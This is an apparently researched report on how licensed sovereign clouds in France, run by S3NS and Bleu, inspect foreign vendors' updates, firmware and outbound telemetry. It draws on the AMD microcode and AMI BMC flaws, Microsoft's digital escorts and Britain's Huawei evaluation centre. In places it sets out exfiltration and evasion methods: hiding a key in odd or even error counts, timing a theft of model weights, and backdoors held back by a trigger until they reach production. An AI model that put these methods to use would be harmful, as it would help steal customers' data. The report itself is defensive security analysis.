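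Francillon's argument is stronger for a well-run cloud than for an office network. A firewall that allows only listed destinations blocks connections to any other server, whichever part of the machine opens them. ANSSI requires the operator to keep a list of authorised network flows and filter its administration interfaces accordingly. Goodacre's risk analysis also concerns Intel's vPro hardware, which is mainly for business computers, so it may overstate the exposure of cloud servers. But isolation does little against firmware that only alters or blocks data, because such firmware doesn't need to send anything out.

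These risks extend beyond licensed clouds. According to Techzine, ANSSI head Strubel has pointed out that every cloud service relies on components whose design and updates Europe does not fully control. A cloud running entirely European software on AMD processors would have the same exposure to AMD's microcode. Customers of S3NS and Bleu also depend on the American company that writes their cloud's control plane.

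### Requirement 10.6 and foreign signatures

Requirement 10.6 of ANSSI's rules covers roots of trust. On the technical infrastructure, the operator may use only public-key certificates from a certificate authority in an EU member state. A certificate authority signs these certificates, each of which states that a key belongs to a particular person, server or company. The ceremony that generates the master keys must take place in the EU with the operator present. The requirement might seem at first to ban foreign signatures.

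ANSSI defines the technical infrastructure as all hardware and software components needed to provide the service, which on a literal reading includes processors and their firmware. But rule 10.6 governs the certificates the operator uses. When an AMD processor checks a microcode patch, it relies on AMD's signing arrangements, which the operator did not choose and cannot replace. If 10.6 extended to these, hardly any cloud could comply, since American companies dominate the market for server processors, yet ANSSI has qualified S3NS and other services.

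The requirement therefore most likely covers the certificates that servers, services and administrators use to identify themselves to one another. This is still valuable because it prevents Google's own certificate authority in the United States from creating identities that S3NS's systems accept.

It is not settled whose signature S3NS's machines check on Google's software, but the rule in 10.6 may help answer this. Accepting Google's signature through a certificate from an American authority would seem to breach the rule, which makes it more likely that S3NS re-signs the files it approves. However, a machine can also check a signature against a key alone, without a certificate, and the rule's wording does not clearly cover that case.

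Francillon, a member of a working group on cloud security at the French Académie des technologies, told Techzine that SecNumCloud contains "no direct requirement to prevent firmware backdoors". Requirement 12.10.c, on inspecting incoming material, does apply to the technical infrastructure and so presumably to firmware updates. But with a microcode patch, an operator can do little more than confirm that it comes from the chip maker and test how the server behaves with it. Assessors can still ask about firmware because, as LSTI explains, they supplement ANSSI's minimum list of checks with others suited to the architecture.

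### The AMD microcode flaw

On 25 September 2024, Google security researchers reported a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode signatures, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers had loaded patches that AMD had not signed, and showed that they could forge signatures for patches of their choice. A notice from the server maker MiTAC, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), says AMD had received no reports of real attacks.

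An attacker needs administrator rights on the server to exploit the flaw. Someone with those rights can already do a great deal, so the flaw matters most to customers who use confidential computing to keep administrators out. In a licensed cloud, the operator's administrators and the licensor's host software have these rights, and such customers want to exclude both. AMD confirmed that malicious microcode could read and alter the memory of a virtual machine protected by confidential computing. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) describes wider effects, including incorrect execution of instructions and exposure of data in the processor's privileged mode.

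AMD's EPYC server processors from the 7001 to the 9005 series had the flaw. AMD sent server makers fixes for the 7001 to 9004 series in mid-December 2024 and published its bulletin on 3 February 2025. It added the newer Zen 5 design, used in the 9005 series, to the bulletin on 7 April and planned to release the 9005 fix that month. Operators had to get the new startup firmware from their server makers and restart each machine. A protected virtual machine can verify the fix through attestation.

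On an unpatched server, AMD's signature no longer guaranteed that the microcode came from AMD. AMD (2026) published more EPYC vulnerabilities in May 2026 and credited researchers at ETH Zurich with reporting two of them.

### The AMI server-management flaw

The AMI flaw was easier to exploit because an attacker did not need an account on the server. In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, disclosed that attackers could bypass the login of MegaRAC, AMI's management firmware, over a network. They could then take control of the server, install malware, tamper with firmware or damage components by changing voltages, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. Eclypsium also warned that an attacker could keep all the servers on the same management network restarting by sending commands to their controllers. NetApp (2025),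 a maker of storage systems, says the flaw could expose sensitive information, let attackers add or change data, and cause denial of service.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI had released patches by 11 March 2025, but each server maker then had to build them into its own update, and installing the update required taking the server out of service, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. NetApp listed four storage models as affected and four similar ones as safe because they ran other firmware versions, so an operator needs a precise inventory of models and firmware versions to know which of its machines are affected.

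On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management controller flaw listed there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. A qualified French operator should have no controllers exposed this way, because ANSSI forbids access to its administration interfaces from public networks. An attacker already inside the management network could still have used the flaw without sending anything through Google's update route or the quarantine. S3NS and Bleu have not named their processors or server makers, so it is unclear whether the AMD or AMI flaw affected them.

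### Reach and controls by layer

The table shows the likely position at S3NS. At Bleu, Microsoft takes Google's place, but Bleu has not said who signs what.

| Layer | Signer | Installer | Possible reach | Main limiting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Google or S3NS | S3NS | Read, alter and block anything in a customer's virtual machine | Quarantine; confidential computing |
| Identity service | Probably S3NS, if it compiles the service | S3NS | Read and alter by impersonation; block logins | Local control; keys outside the cloud that do not rely on its tickets |
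| Key-management service | Google or S3NS | S3NS | Read and alter with access to the encrypted files; block by destroying keys | Customer-held keys with a backup |
| Storage service | Google or S3NS | S3NS | Read and alter unencrypted files; delete any file or return an old version | Encryption before upload; separate backups |
| Scheduler | Google or S3NS | S3NS | Block programs across the cloud; read and alter indirectly | Quarantine; staged installation |
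| Processor microcode | Processor maker | S3NS, through startup firmware or the host system | Read, alter and block anything on the server | Maker's signature; attestation of the version |
| Graphics-chip firmware | Chip maker | S3NS | Read and alter weights in graphics memory; block the chip | Maker's signature; control of versions |
| Server-management firmware | Usually the server maker | S3NS | Block the server; read and alter through its access to system resources | Separate management network; prompt fixes |

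## What leaves the cloud through telemetry, crash reports and remote support

Hostile code that has read a key or a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. A firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations blocks most routes, but a licensed cloud usually keeps one open to the licensor, whose programmers receive reports on how their software is performing. Remote support is riskier than these reports because an engineer directing repairs on a running system may be able to alter or block data as well as read it.

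### What a licensor needs back

| What goes back | Why the licensor may want it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics, such as processor load and error counts | To spot slow or failing components | When a customer is busy, and on what scale |
| Logs | To reconstruct the events before a fault | User names, file names and search terms, and sometimes a password that a program recorded by mistake |
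| Crash reports | To find the faulty line of code | Anything the program held in memory, including documents, keys and weights |
| Billing and usage totals | To work out the licence fee | Which services a customer uses, and how heavily |
| Support tickets | To repair a fault that defeats the operator | Screenshots, sample files and details of the customer's systems |

Crash reports need the most care. When a program fails, the system can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for programmers to study. A short dump lists the functions that were running and a few of their values. A full dump of a server with a terabyte of memory can be just as large and can include whatever data customers' programs were handling at the time. Cryptographic keys are easy to miss in a dump because they look like random bytes. Microsoft at first blamed a crash dump for the loss of the signing key that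 the Storm-0558 hackers used, though it never found a dump containing the key.

Even billing data can reveal what a customer is doing. Patience reports that S3NS rents out its Nvidia H100 graphics chips in groups of eight. A bill for forty such groups, running day and night for two months, would suggest that the customer was training a large model.

These are accidental leaks or side effects. A programmer at the licensor could also leak data on purpose, for instance by writing code that copies a key into the identifier field of an error report.

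Google can support some clouds without a live channel for sending data back to it. Google (2025) describes one product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, as built to stay disconnected permanently. Clarence, a joint venture of the telecoms company Proximus and LuxConnect, runs it in Luxembourg. Metrics, logs and alerts stay inside the installation, according to Google Cloud's *Monitoring and logging overview*. S3NS runs a different product, but this example suggests that S3NS could send Google very little data if it accepted slower repairs.

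### Requirement 12.14 on outbound data

An order from the French prime minister made SecNumCloud 3.2 compulsory for the most sensitive state data in private clouds, according to *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire pour les données* (Boero, 2026). ANSSI's rules on outbound data are therefore now legally binding for that data.

Under requirement 12.14, the operator must be able to inspect and delete data leaving the technical infrastructure. ANSSI gives billing information and incident logs as examples. The operator must also be able to remove anything that could compromise the confidentiality of customers' data. The inspection equipment must meet the same conditions as the equipment for incoming updates.

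The requirement specifies what the operator must be able to do, but it sets no maximum volume and does not oblige anyone to examine every message. An operator could therefore own the right equipment and still let nearly everything through.

Rule 19.6.c is stricter because it denies non-EU suppliers technical access to customers' data outright. It also applies to European suppliers that a non-EU company controls, and it covers technical data that contains information about customers, such as infrastructure logs, user identities and access settings. A log containing a customer's user names must therefore not reach Google or a European subsidiary of Google, even if S3NS has approved the transfer.

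Another rule, 19.2.d, requires the operator to store and process technical data within the EU, and it lists infrastructure logs with no exception for cleaned ones. Taken literally, it would keep even a log without customer details from Google's engineers in California, yet 12.14 implies that some logs will leave. ANSSI may not count a cleaned extract as technical data, which would be the more practical reading.

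Data can also leave on hardware. The operator may give a disk to its maker or another third party only if the customer data on it is encrypted or the operator has securely overwritten it.

None of this limits customers' own traffic. When an insurer downloads a file from its virtual machine, the file leaves by a different route from the infrastructure's logs, and the insurer decides where it goes.

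### Outbound controls at S3NS and Bleu

The Boundary Proxy, the gateway that stops Google's incoming updates, also handles outgoing traffic. Google Cloud says the partner must review and approve whatever leaves. It does not say whether a person approves each message or S3NS approves each type of message once and software applies the decision. Metrics can arrive every few seconds, so S3NS almost certainly approves those by type.

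Google uses the same name for a component of Google Distributed Cloud. The listing for Google Cloud's video *Empowering data observability, privacy, and protection from edge to cloud* (2024) describes a demonstration in which the proxy intercepts management traffic between a customer's site and Google, so that the customer can analyse it and produce audit logs. If the proxy at S3NS works the same way, S3NS can check what it sent to Google, which would help it investigate a leak, but only after Google had received the data.

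Customers' bills may not need to leave France. According to Google Cloud, the partner's cloud handles billing without connecting to Google Cloud, and customers' consumption does not appear in Google's console. If the licence fee depends on use, S3NS could report a monthly total for each service without naming customers.

Google's Inspectability Platform brings the cloud's logs together and looks for anomalies inside the cloud, such as a storage server that starts sending far more error reports than the others. Thales says that its security centre and S3NS's both monitor the infrastructure.

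Many of these logs come from software that Google wrote, and a malicious component could omit its own activity from them. It is harder to hide activity from network probes because they monitor the traffic itself. ANSSI requires probes that cover every connection between the service and outside systems.

Bleu's chief executive, Jean Coumaros, describes full two-way visibility, which matches requirement 12.14, but he does not explain what equipment or tests Bleu uses. Microsoft 365 also creates a route that Bleu may not control, because programs such as Word and Outlook can run on a customer's own computers and send diagnostic data from there. This traffic need not pass through Bleu's data centres, so the customer has to restrict it with its own settings and firewall.

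### How long a theft would take

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Stealing it over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the gateway let out only one gigabyte a day, the theft would take 1,000 days, and the model would be nearly three years old by the end.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 1 GB a day |
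|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| The insurer's 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 3 hours | 140 days |
| The same 70 billion weights, rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 47 minutes | 35 days |
| A small set of added weights | 200 MB | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 3 microseconds | 3 milliseconds |

Rounding makes a model much smaller but slightly worse, and hostile code could do it before sending anything. Adapters are even easier to steal. Many companies adapt a public model to their own purpose by training one of these small files of extra weights, rather than training a whole model from scratch. Customers can run public models such as Gemma, Mistral and Llama on PREMI3NS, according to *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026), a guide by the consultancy Wavestone, S3NS and Google Cloud. A thief who downloads the same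 public model needs only the adapter, which would fit within a single day's allowance.

A daily limit also works only if ordinary traffic is small. In a cloud that normally sends out a terabyte of logs a day, a thief could send out a one-terabyte model over a month and add only about 3% to the total. The gateway would have to limit the combined traffic from all servers, because with a separate limit for each server, a thief could send a small part of the model from each of many servers.

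No practical volume limit would stop a 32-byte key from leaving the cloud. Two ordinary 16-byte request identifiers could carry it. Even if the gateway let through only one error count a minute, a hostile program could send the key's 256 bits in a little over four hours by making each count odd or even to signal one bit.

A stolen encryption key is useless without the encrypted file. If the only copy of a terabyte of weights is at S3NS, the thief still has to get the terabyte out under the same volume limit. The key becomes useful sooner if another encrypted copy exists, such as a backup in an ordinary cloud or a disk that a dishonest employee has taken.

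Keys that prove identity can be more dangerous. A thief with a customer's login key, or with the key that signs the cloud's identity tickets, needs only a network path to a system that accepts it. Customers often manage their services over public networks, and ANSSI's rules provide for this. The thief could pose as the customer and download the weights the way the customer would, where the limit on telemetry does not apply. Customers can reduce this danger by accepting logins only from their own networks, replacing keys often and setting an alarm for unusually large downloads.

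Volume limits on telemetry are thus worth having for large models, but S3NS has to protect keys by controlling what the messages contain.

### Recognising sensitive content in Google's formats

Google's engineers decide what their software reports and in what form. Much of Google's software uses Protocol Buffers, a compact format that identifies fields by number instead of name. A reviewer would have trouble making sense of a message without the schema, a separate file that lists what each number means. S3NS has access to Google's source code, which should include the schemas, so it can probably decode most of what leaves the cloud.

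A reviewer who can decode a message still cannot be sure it is safe. The schema may label a field as a request identifier, but the value in it could be a harmless random number or half of an encryption key. Inspecting the value does not help, because a good key is indistinguishable from random data.

A filter that searches for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers catches many accidental leaks, but hostile code can defeat it by scrambling the data first. A safer filter allows only listed fields with values in permitted ranges and deletes everything else. If an update adds a field to a report, the gateway drops that field until someone at S3NS approves it.

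S3NS could also rewrite each report before sending it, replacing Google's identifiers with its own, rounding the numbers and combining several hours of counts. This would destroy most hidden messages, though a patient programmer might still encode a few bits. It would also make the reports less useful. For example, if Google's engineers needed to trace a failed request, S3NS would have to look up the original identifier for them.

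Free text and crash dumps do not suit this method because their contents are unpredictable. The safest course is to keep the dumps in France, have S3NS's engineers study them and send Google only the names of the functions that failed. Wavestone describes S3NS's operations and support staff as certified by Google Cloud and autonomous in running the services. But staff who can run a large database may not be able to find a fault in its code, so for the hardest faults S3NS may have to choose between a long repair and a fuller report to Google.

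S3NS could test for accidental leaks by filling the quarantine environment with invented customer records containing distinctive words, making programs crash, and searching the outgoing reports for those words. The test would miss hostile code that scrambled the words or stayed inactive until it was running in production.

### Remote maintenance under requirement 12.13

When reports are not enough to find a fault, an outside engineer may need to work on the system remotely. Requirement 12.13 allows this for people who have passed the staff-selection checks in ANSSI's rule 7.1.b. Anyone else must connect through a secure gateway while someone who has passed those checks supervises in real time. The supervisor can allow or forbid actions and ask for explanations.

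The gateway must authenticate the engineer and the engineer's machine, keep a reliable record of what the engineer does, and prevent information from leaking out. The operator must log the work as administration and withdraw access when the work ends. A separate rule, 19.2.c, requires administration to be done from within the EU, so an engineer in California seems to be excluded even under supervision.

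The rules are looser for customer support. An operator may provide support from outside the EU if it documents which operations this covers and how it controls and supervises them from within the EU. The service agreement must state whether the operator allows remote access and where any support from outside the EU is based.

S3NS says it does not rely on Google's staff for any of this work. Wavestone says that S3NS's operations and support teams are based in France and staffed by European nationals, and that Google has no access to data, systems or customer environments. Patience reports that no technical mechanism lets Google obtain the data unilaterally.

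Google Cloud words its assurance more narrowly: "Standard Google operators have no direct access." This does not rule out access by other Google operators, or indirect access. For example, a Google engineer could tell an S3NS administrator over the phone what to type. The engineer would have no direct access and could not act unilaterally, but would still influence what happens on the machine. Microsoft used a similar arrangement for the US Defense Department.

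### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft, which has a large workforce abroad, met this requirement by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. A foreign engineer described a job, such as installing a fix or changing a firewall, and the escort copied the engineer's commands into the government's cloud. Some of the data there directly supported military operations, though none of it was classified.

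Many escorts knew much less about the systems than the engineers they supervised. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. Around 2016, a project manager involved in hiring escorts warned Microsoft that the low pay would not attract people able to spot problems. These witnesses knew the work firsthand, so their account of the skill gap is credible, but they describe a risk rather than a known theft.

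Microsoft replied that the arrangement complied with US government requirements, that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received specific training. Its contractor Insight Global said it checked candidates' technical skills. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department* (Dudley, 2025) also describes Lockbox, Microsoft's internal review of requests. These safeguards can help, but a reviewer usually sees a harmful command in a log only after it has run, and has to understand the command to recognize the harm.

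Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. The security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers or the company's operations in China.

Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's systems that same month. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain them, but the rules the Pentagon issued in September exclude only people from adversarial countries. ProPublica reported that the rules keep escorts and require them to be technically qualified in the system involved. Logs must record the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer, the commands used and the settings changed. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) reports that a new law in December barred anyone based in China or another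 adversarial country from the Pentagon's cloud systems. Microsoft confirmed using a similar arrangement in another government cloud but would not tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts.

Under French requirement 12.13, the supervisor must have passed the staff checks but need not have expertise in the system under repair. The Pentagon has now closed this gap in its own rules. The French supervisor's task may also be harder than an escort's. Escorts entered the commands themselves and could pause before each one, whereas the French gateway lets the outside engineer operate the system while the supervisor follows at the engineer's pace.

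S3NS has two advantages over the American arrangement. Its supervisors would work for the operator, while the escorts worked for Microsoft or its contractors. It also employs people who analyse Google's code every day and should understand more of what an engineer is doing than the escorts did. Bleu licenses its technology from Microsoft, which devised the escort system, so Bleu's customers have good reason to ask who would supervise Microsoft's engineers and what those supervisors know about the software.

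Support can also bring code in. If a Google engineer dictates a script to an S3NS administrator, the script can do as much as an update but reaches production without passing through the Boundary Proxy or quarantine. ANSSI's rule on incoming material covers tools from suppliers, so S3NS should test such a script in quarantine before running it. During an outage, S3NS staff would be under strong pressure to skip that test.

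## What inspection of an update can and cannot detect

Testing an update or script in quarantine helps only if the tests can reveal what is wrong with it. An operator can choose among six main methods.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Cost at S3NS's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Which key approved the file, and that the file is unchanged | Hostile code signed by the key's owner or a thief | Negligible |
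| Source review | What the programmers wrote | Subtle flaws, and anything added during compilation | Very high if people read everything |
| Binary analysis | What the machine will execute | Code with a disguised purpose | Modest for computing, high for expert follow-up |
| Comparison of behaviour | What the new version did differently in tests | Functions that stay inactive during the tests | Moderate, mainly for a realistic test environment |
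| Reproducible build | That a binary came from particular source code | Flaws in the source, or in a compiler that all the builders share | High to set up, low for each later update |
| Public release log | That the licensor has openly listed this exact file | Harmful code in a listed file | Low |

### Signatures and source code

A signature check takes a fraction of a second, so S3NS can apply it to every file. It detects changes made to a file after signing, but not those made before. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, customers installed malicious updates that had the company's genuine signature.

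Source review is the best way to learn what software is for, because source code contains the programmers' comments and the names they gave to variables and functions. An experienced reader might notice, for example, that a storage service requests login tickets when it has no reason to. But at 300 lines an hour, a common pace for careful work, one person needs about two years to read a million lines, and a large cloud contains many millions. Reviewers therefore concentrate on recent changes and sensitive components, and use automated tools to search the rest for known types of error.

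### Binaries and behaviour

Binary analysis examines the file the machine will run. A disassembler lists its instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something resembling source code. Most names and comments disappear in compilation, so an analyst may see that a function rearranges some numbers without knowing why. Tools can still find clues, such as a new network address or a call to a function that reads other programs' memory.

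Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as copy a key. Any inspection tool must therefore raise some false alarms, miss some harmful code or leave some files undecided.

Analysing the files takes relatively little computing power. If each analysis took ten minutes, 13,700 files a day, the upper limit for S3NS, would occupy about 95 processor cores. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of harmless files still has to recognise the one hostile update among the files the tools flag.

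Comparing a new version's behaviour with that of the old version works well against careless attackers. A developer discovered the XZ Utils backdoor in 2024 after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. However, every legitimate update changes behaviour too, so S3NS has to rely partly on Google to explain which changes it intended.

A careful attacker can also make hostile code wait for a trigger, such as a date, a customer's name or a secret number. If the trigger were a 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to get through them all. Binary analysis might find the instructions that check for the number, which is a good reason to combine it with testing. The quarantine environment also has no customer data, so hostile code could stay inactive until it detected the traffic of a busy cloud. S3NS could make such code harder to hide by simulating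 customers and moving the test machines' clocks forward.

### Thompson's compiler

Source code cannot run until a compiler translates it into a binary. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a hostile compiler could turn clean source code into a hostile program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had presented the argument in an award lecture in October 1983 (Cox, 2023, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*).

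Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a backdoor that let him in. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it added both changes to the copy. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who rebuilt the compiler from the clean source had to use the existing binary, and so got another compiler with both changes.

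Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have tampered with an assembler, a loader or even hardware microcode instead of a compiler, and that such tampering is harder to detect at lower levels (reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015).

Thompson had also tried the compiler backdoor on colleagues. According to *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on his lecture, someone in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Comparing file sizes revealed a backdoor that was not visible in the source code, but only because a mistake in the backdoor made the compiler grow.

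The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a more reliable test, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from an independent source. The resulting binary differs from the suspect one because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job. The tester then compiles the same source again, once with the new binary and once with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is clean and always gives the same output for the same input, the two results will match bit for bit. To pass the test, an attacker would have to plant compatible hostile code in both compilers.

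The test does not find flaws in the compiler's source code or in the processor that runs it, so it solves only part of Thompson's problem. It is practical, though, because testers run it on the compiler rather than on the millions of files the compiler produces. For S3NS, it would matter most for the components its own staff compile. If Google supplied both the source code and the compiler, compiling in France would give little protection against a hostile compiler.

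### Reproducible builds and public logs

With reproducible builds, S3NS could check the components that Google probably sends as binaries. It would compile the source code it can already read and compare the results with Google's files. Hostile code added on Google's build machines would show up as a difference.

Making every build repeatable is the hard part. Many compilers and packaging tools write the current time into the file or process the inputs in a varying order. The two builders must also use exactly the same versions of their tools. Once engineers have removed these differences, each further comparison requires little more than a second compilation. Bazel, the open-source version of Google's own build tool, aims for this kind of repeatability, so Google may already have removed many of these differences.

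A public release log addresses a different concern, that the licensor might prepare a special version for one operator. The licensor adds the fingerprint of each release to a list that it can extend but cannot secretly rewrite. Machines then refuse any file whose fingerprint is not on the list. The log's keeper arranges the fingerprints in a tree, so a machine can confirm that a file is listed without downloading the whole list. In a log of five million files, this takes about 23 fingerprints, or 736 bytes.

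With a public log, a licensor could not send out a special version without leaving evidence. But few operators run Google Cloud Dedicated, and a file that only S3NS receives might have an innocent explanation, such as a French configuration. Thales will soon be able to make a useful check itself by comparing the updates Google sends to S3NS with those it sends to the new German company. Neither Thales nor Google Cloud mentions a public log or such a comparison when describing how updates reach S3NS.

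### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has the longest public experience of vetting a foreign supplier's code. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff look for weaknesses in the Huawei products that British telecoms operators use. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, oversees the technical work.

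Huawei employs the staff of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. It has also always paid for the centre, the minister Oliver Dowden told MPs in 2020, according to Verdict. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected to this "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, recommended keeping the staff at Huawei. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated outsiders' access to the code. The review instead gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff and proposed an oversight board, which began work in 2014 with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei executive as deputy.

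The centre's staff need the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and outside auditors check each year that the centre operates independently of Huawei's headquarters. The centre had 38 employees at the end of 2018, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019). They completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. Google's updates reach S3NS daily, so Google could replace a component many times between two evaluations on that schedule.

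The centre's greatest difficulty was establishing that the source code it read matched the code running in British networks. Staff first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending them only part of the code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that, after considerable effort by both sides, a single product could be built repeatably from source. No British operator could install that version of the product, a piece of broadband equipment, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

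The centre then investigated why the other builds failed. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its tools could produce different output from the same source. Components with the same version number sometimes differed significantly. By the end of 2019, eight years after the first attempt, the centre had verified eight product builds. To pass, the two files had to be equivalent and inspectors had to be able to explain any differences, but the files did not have to match bit for bit. Huawei still treated this as a special project for Britain instead of making it part of its normal process.

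The HCSEC Oversight Board's confidence fell as it learned more. Its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance", at first largely because nobody could trace the installed programs back to the code that the centre had examined. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited Huawei with fixing particular faults but found no overall improvement in the quality of its software during 2020. CorpSignals' directory entry *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* listed the centre's company as still active in December 2025.

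The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 alone, but finding them did not ensure that the next version was sound. When Huawei repaired some critical flaws in 2019, it also added a command that switched off other protective checks. An operator therefore needs to inspect an urgent security fix as carefully as any other update.

Having to inspect different versions of the same product added to the centre's work. In 2019 it had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei said they all came from a single global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on other countries' inspections. A public log would have helped here.

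S3NS is better placed than the Huawei centre. Its inspectors don't work for the supplier whose code they examine, and Google's build process is probably far more orderly than Huawei's was. But S3NS also sells the software it inspects, so it can lose business if it delays or rejects an update. It also has no counterpart to the British board, which reported publicly each year on what the inspectors could not verify.

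### Microsoft's source-viewing programme

Microsoft gives governments more limited access. Under its Government Security Program, which began in 2003, approved agencies can read the source code of products such as Windows and Office, either online or at Microsoft's transparency centres, including one in Brussels.

The visiting experts work for their own governments, which avoids the main objection to the Huawei centre. But the Huawei centre had permanent staff, test networks and regular contact with the supplier's engineers, while a visiting agency has to choose what to read in the time available. The agency also has to link the code it has read to the programs that customers run, a problem that occupied the centre for eight years. The programme offers Bleu's customers little direct assurance, because access for a national agency would not give Bleu's staff the right to read the code, and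 a review of Windows would not cover the daily changes to Microsoft's cloud services.

### Backdoors that look like bugs

The Huawei centre found default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors. A spy could have planted any of these, or a careless programmer could have left them there. According to the 2013 government review, genuine design weaknesses or coding errors could explain all the flaws found up to then. The NCSC later said it did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference.

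The large number of elementary mistakes supports that judgement, but it would also have made a deliberate flaw harder to recognise. Signs of concealment are not necessarily evidence of espionage either. The NCSC suspected that some Huawei developers were hiding bad coding practice instead of correcting it.

Malicious code can differ from harmless code by a single character. In 2003, an intruder added a line to a copy of the Linux source code with one equals sign where a programmer would normally write two. The missing sign turned a check for whether a user was the administrator into an instruction that made the user the administrator. It looked like a common typing mistake, but Linux developers became suspicious because the change had no matching record in the main copy of the code.

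In that case, the change's history was better evidence of intent than its content. The NCSC wanted Huawei to be able to trace each binary back to both the code and the people who wrote it. S3NS could ask Google for the same information. A record of who wrote and approved each line would help investigators see whether several suspicious errors had the same author, though it would not prove intent.

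S3NS can block a dangerous update without knowing whether the flaw is deliberate. Deciding whom to tell is harder, because asking Google about the flaw could warn the person responsible. The Huawei centre normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. When a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details, as it did in 2019. Thales does not describe a similar arrangement for S3NS.

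### What SecNumCloud evaluators check

ANSSI's evaluation grid lists each SecNumCloud requirement with the minimum checks assessors must carry out. LSTI explains that an evaluation manager draws up a plan and an ANSSI officer approves it. The team then records its findings, any breaches and references to the evidence, and ANSSI uses these to decide on the qualification.

Assessors checking requirement 12.10.c, the rule on incoming material, will therefore probably look for the separate inspection zone, the logs and the auditable code. LSTI does not describe how they judge whether the inspection would detect a hostile update.

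Jean-Paul Smets argued in *Confiance numérique ou autonomie, il faut choisir* (2023) that the qualification treats free and proprietary software unequally. He wrote that operators have to verify each contribution to free software line by line, while for proprietary software a contract with the clauses ANSSI requires can be enough. Smets does not name the clause behind this claim, and he founded Nexedi, a free-software company that competes with American suppliers. He was also writing before S3NS qualified, and S3NS says it has source access and analyses binaries. His criticism is still a reason not to assume that every qualified operator examines its supplier's code as closely as S3NS says it does.

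A test with planted flaws would provide better evidence. An outside team would alter some updates, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many the inspectors caught. If the inspectors caught 20 out of 20, one could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of similar flaws. If they caught 100 out of 100, the figure would rise to 97%. These figures would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, so the testers would need to include delayed triggers, configuration changes and ordinary-looking bugs. They would also need to count false alarms, because an inspector who rejected every update would catch every planted flaw.

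Neither Thales nor LSTI mentions testing with planted flaws when describing S3NS's quarantine or the SecNumCloud audit. S3NS could publish the detection rate from such a test without revealing its security criteria or the flaws used.

### AI-aided decompilation

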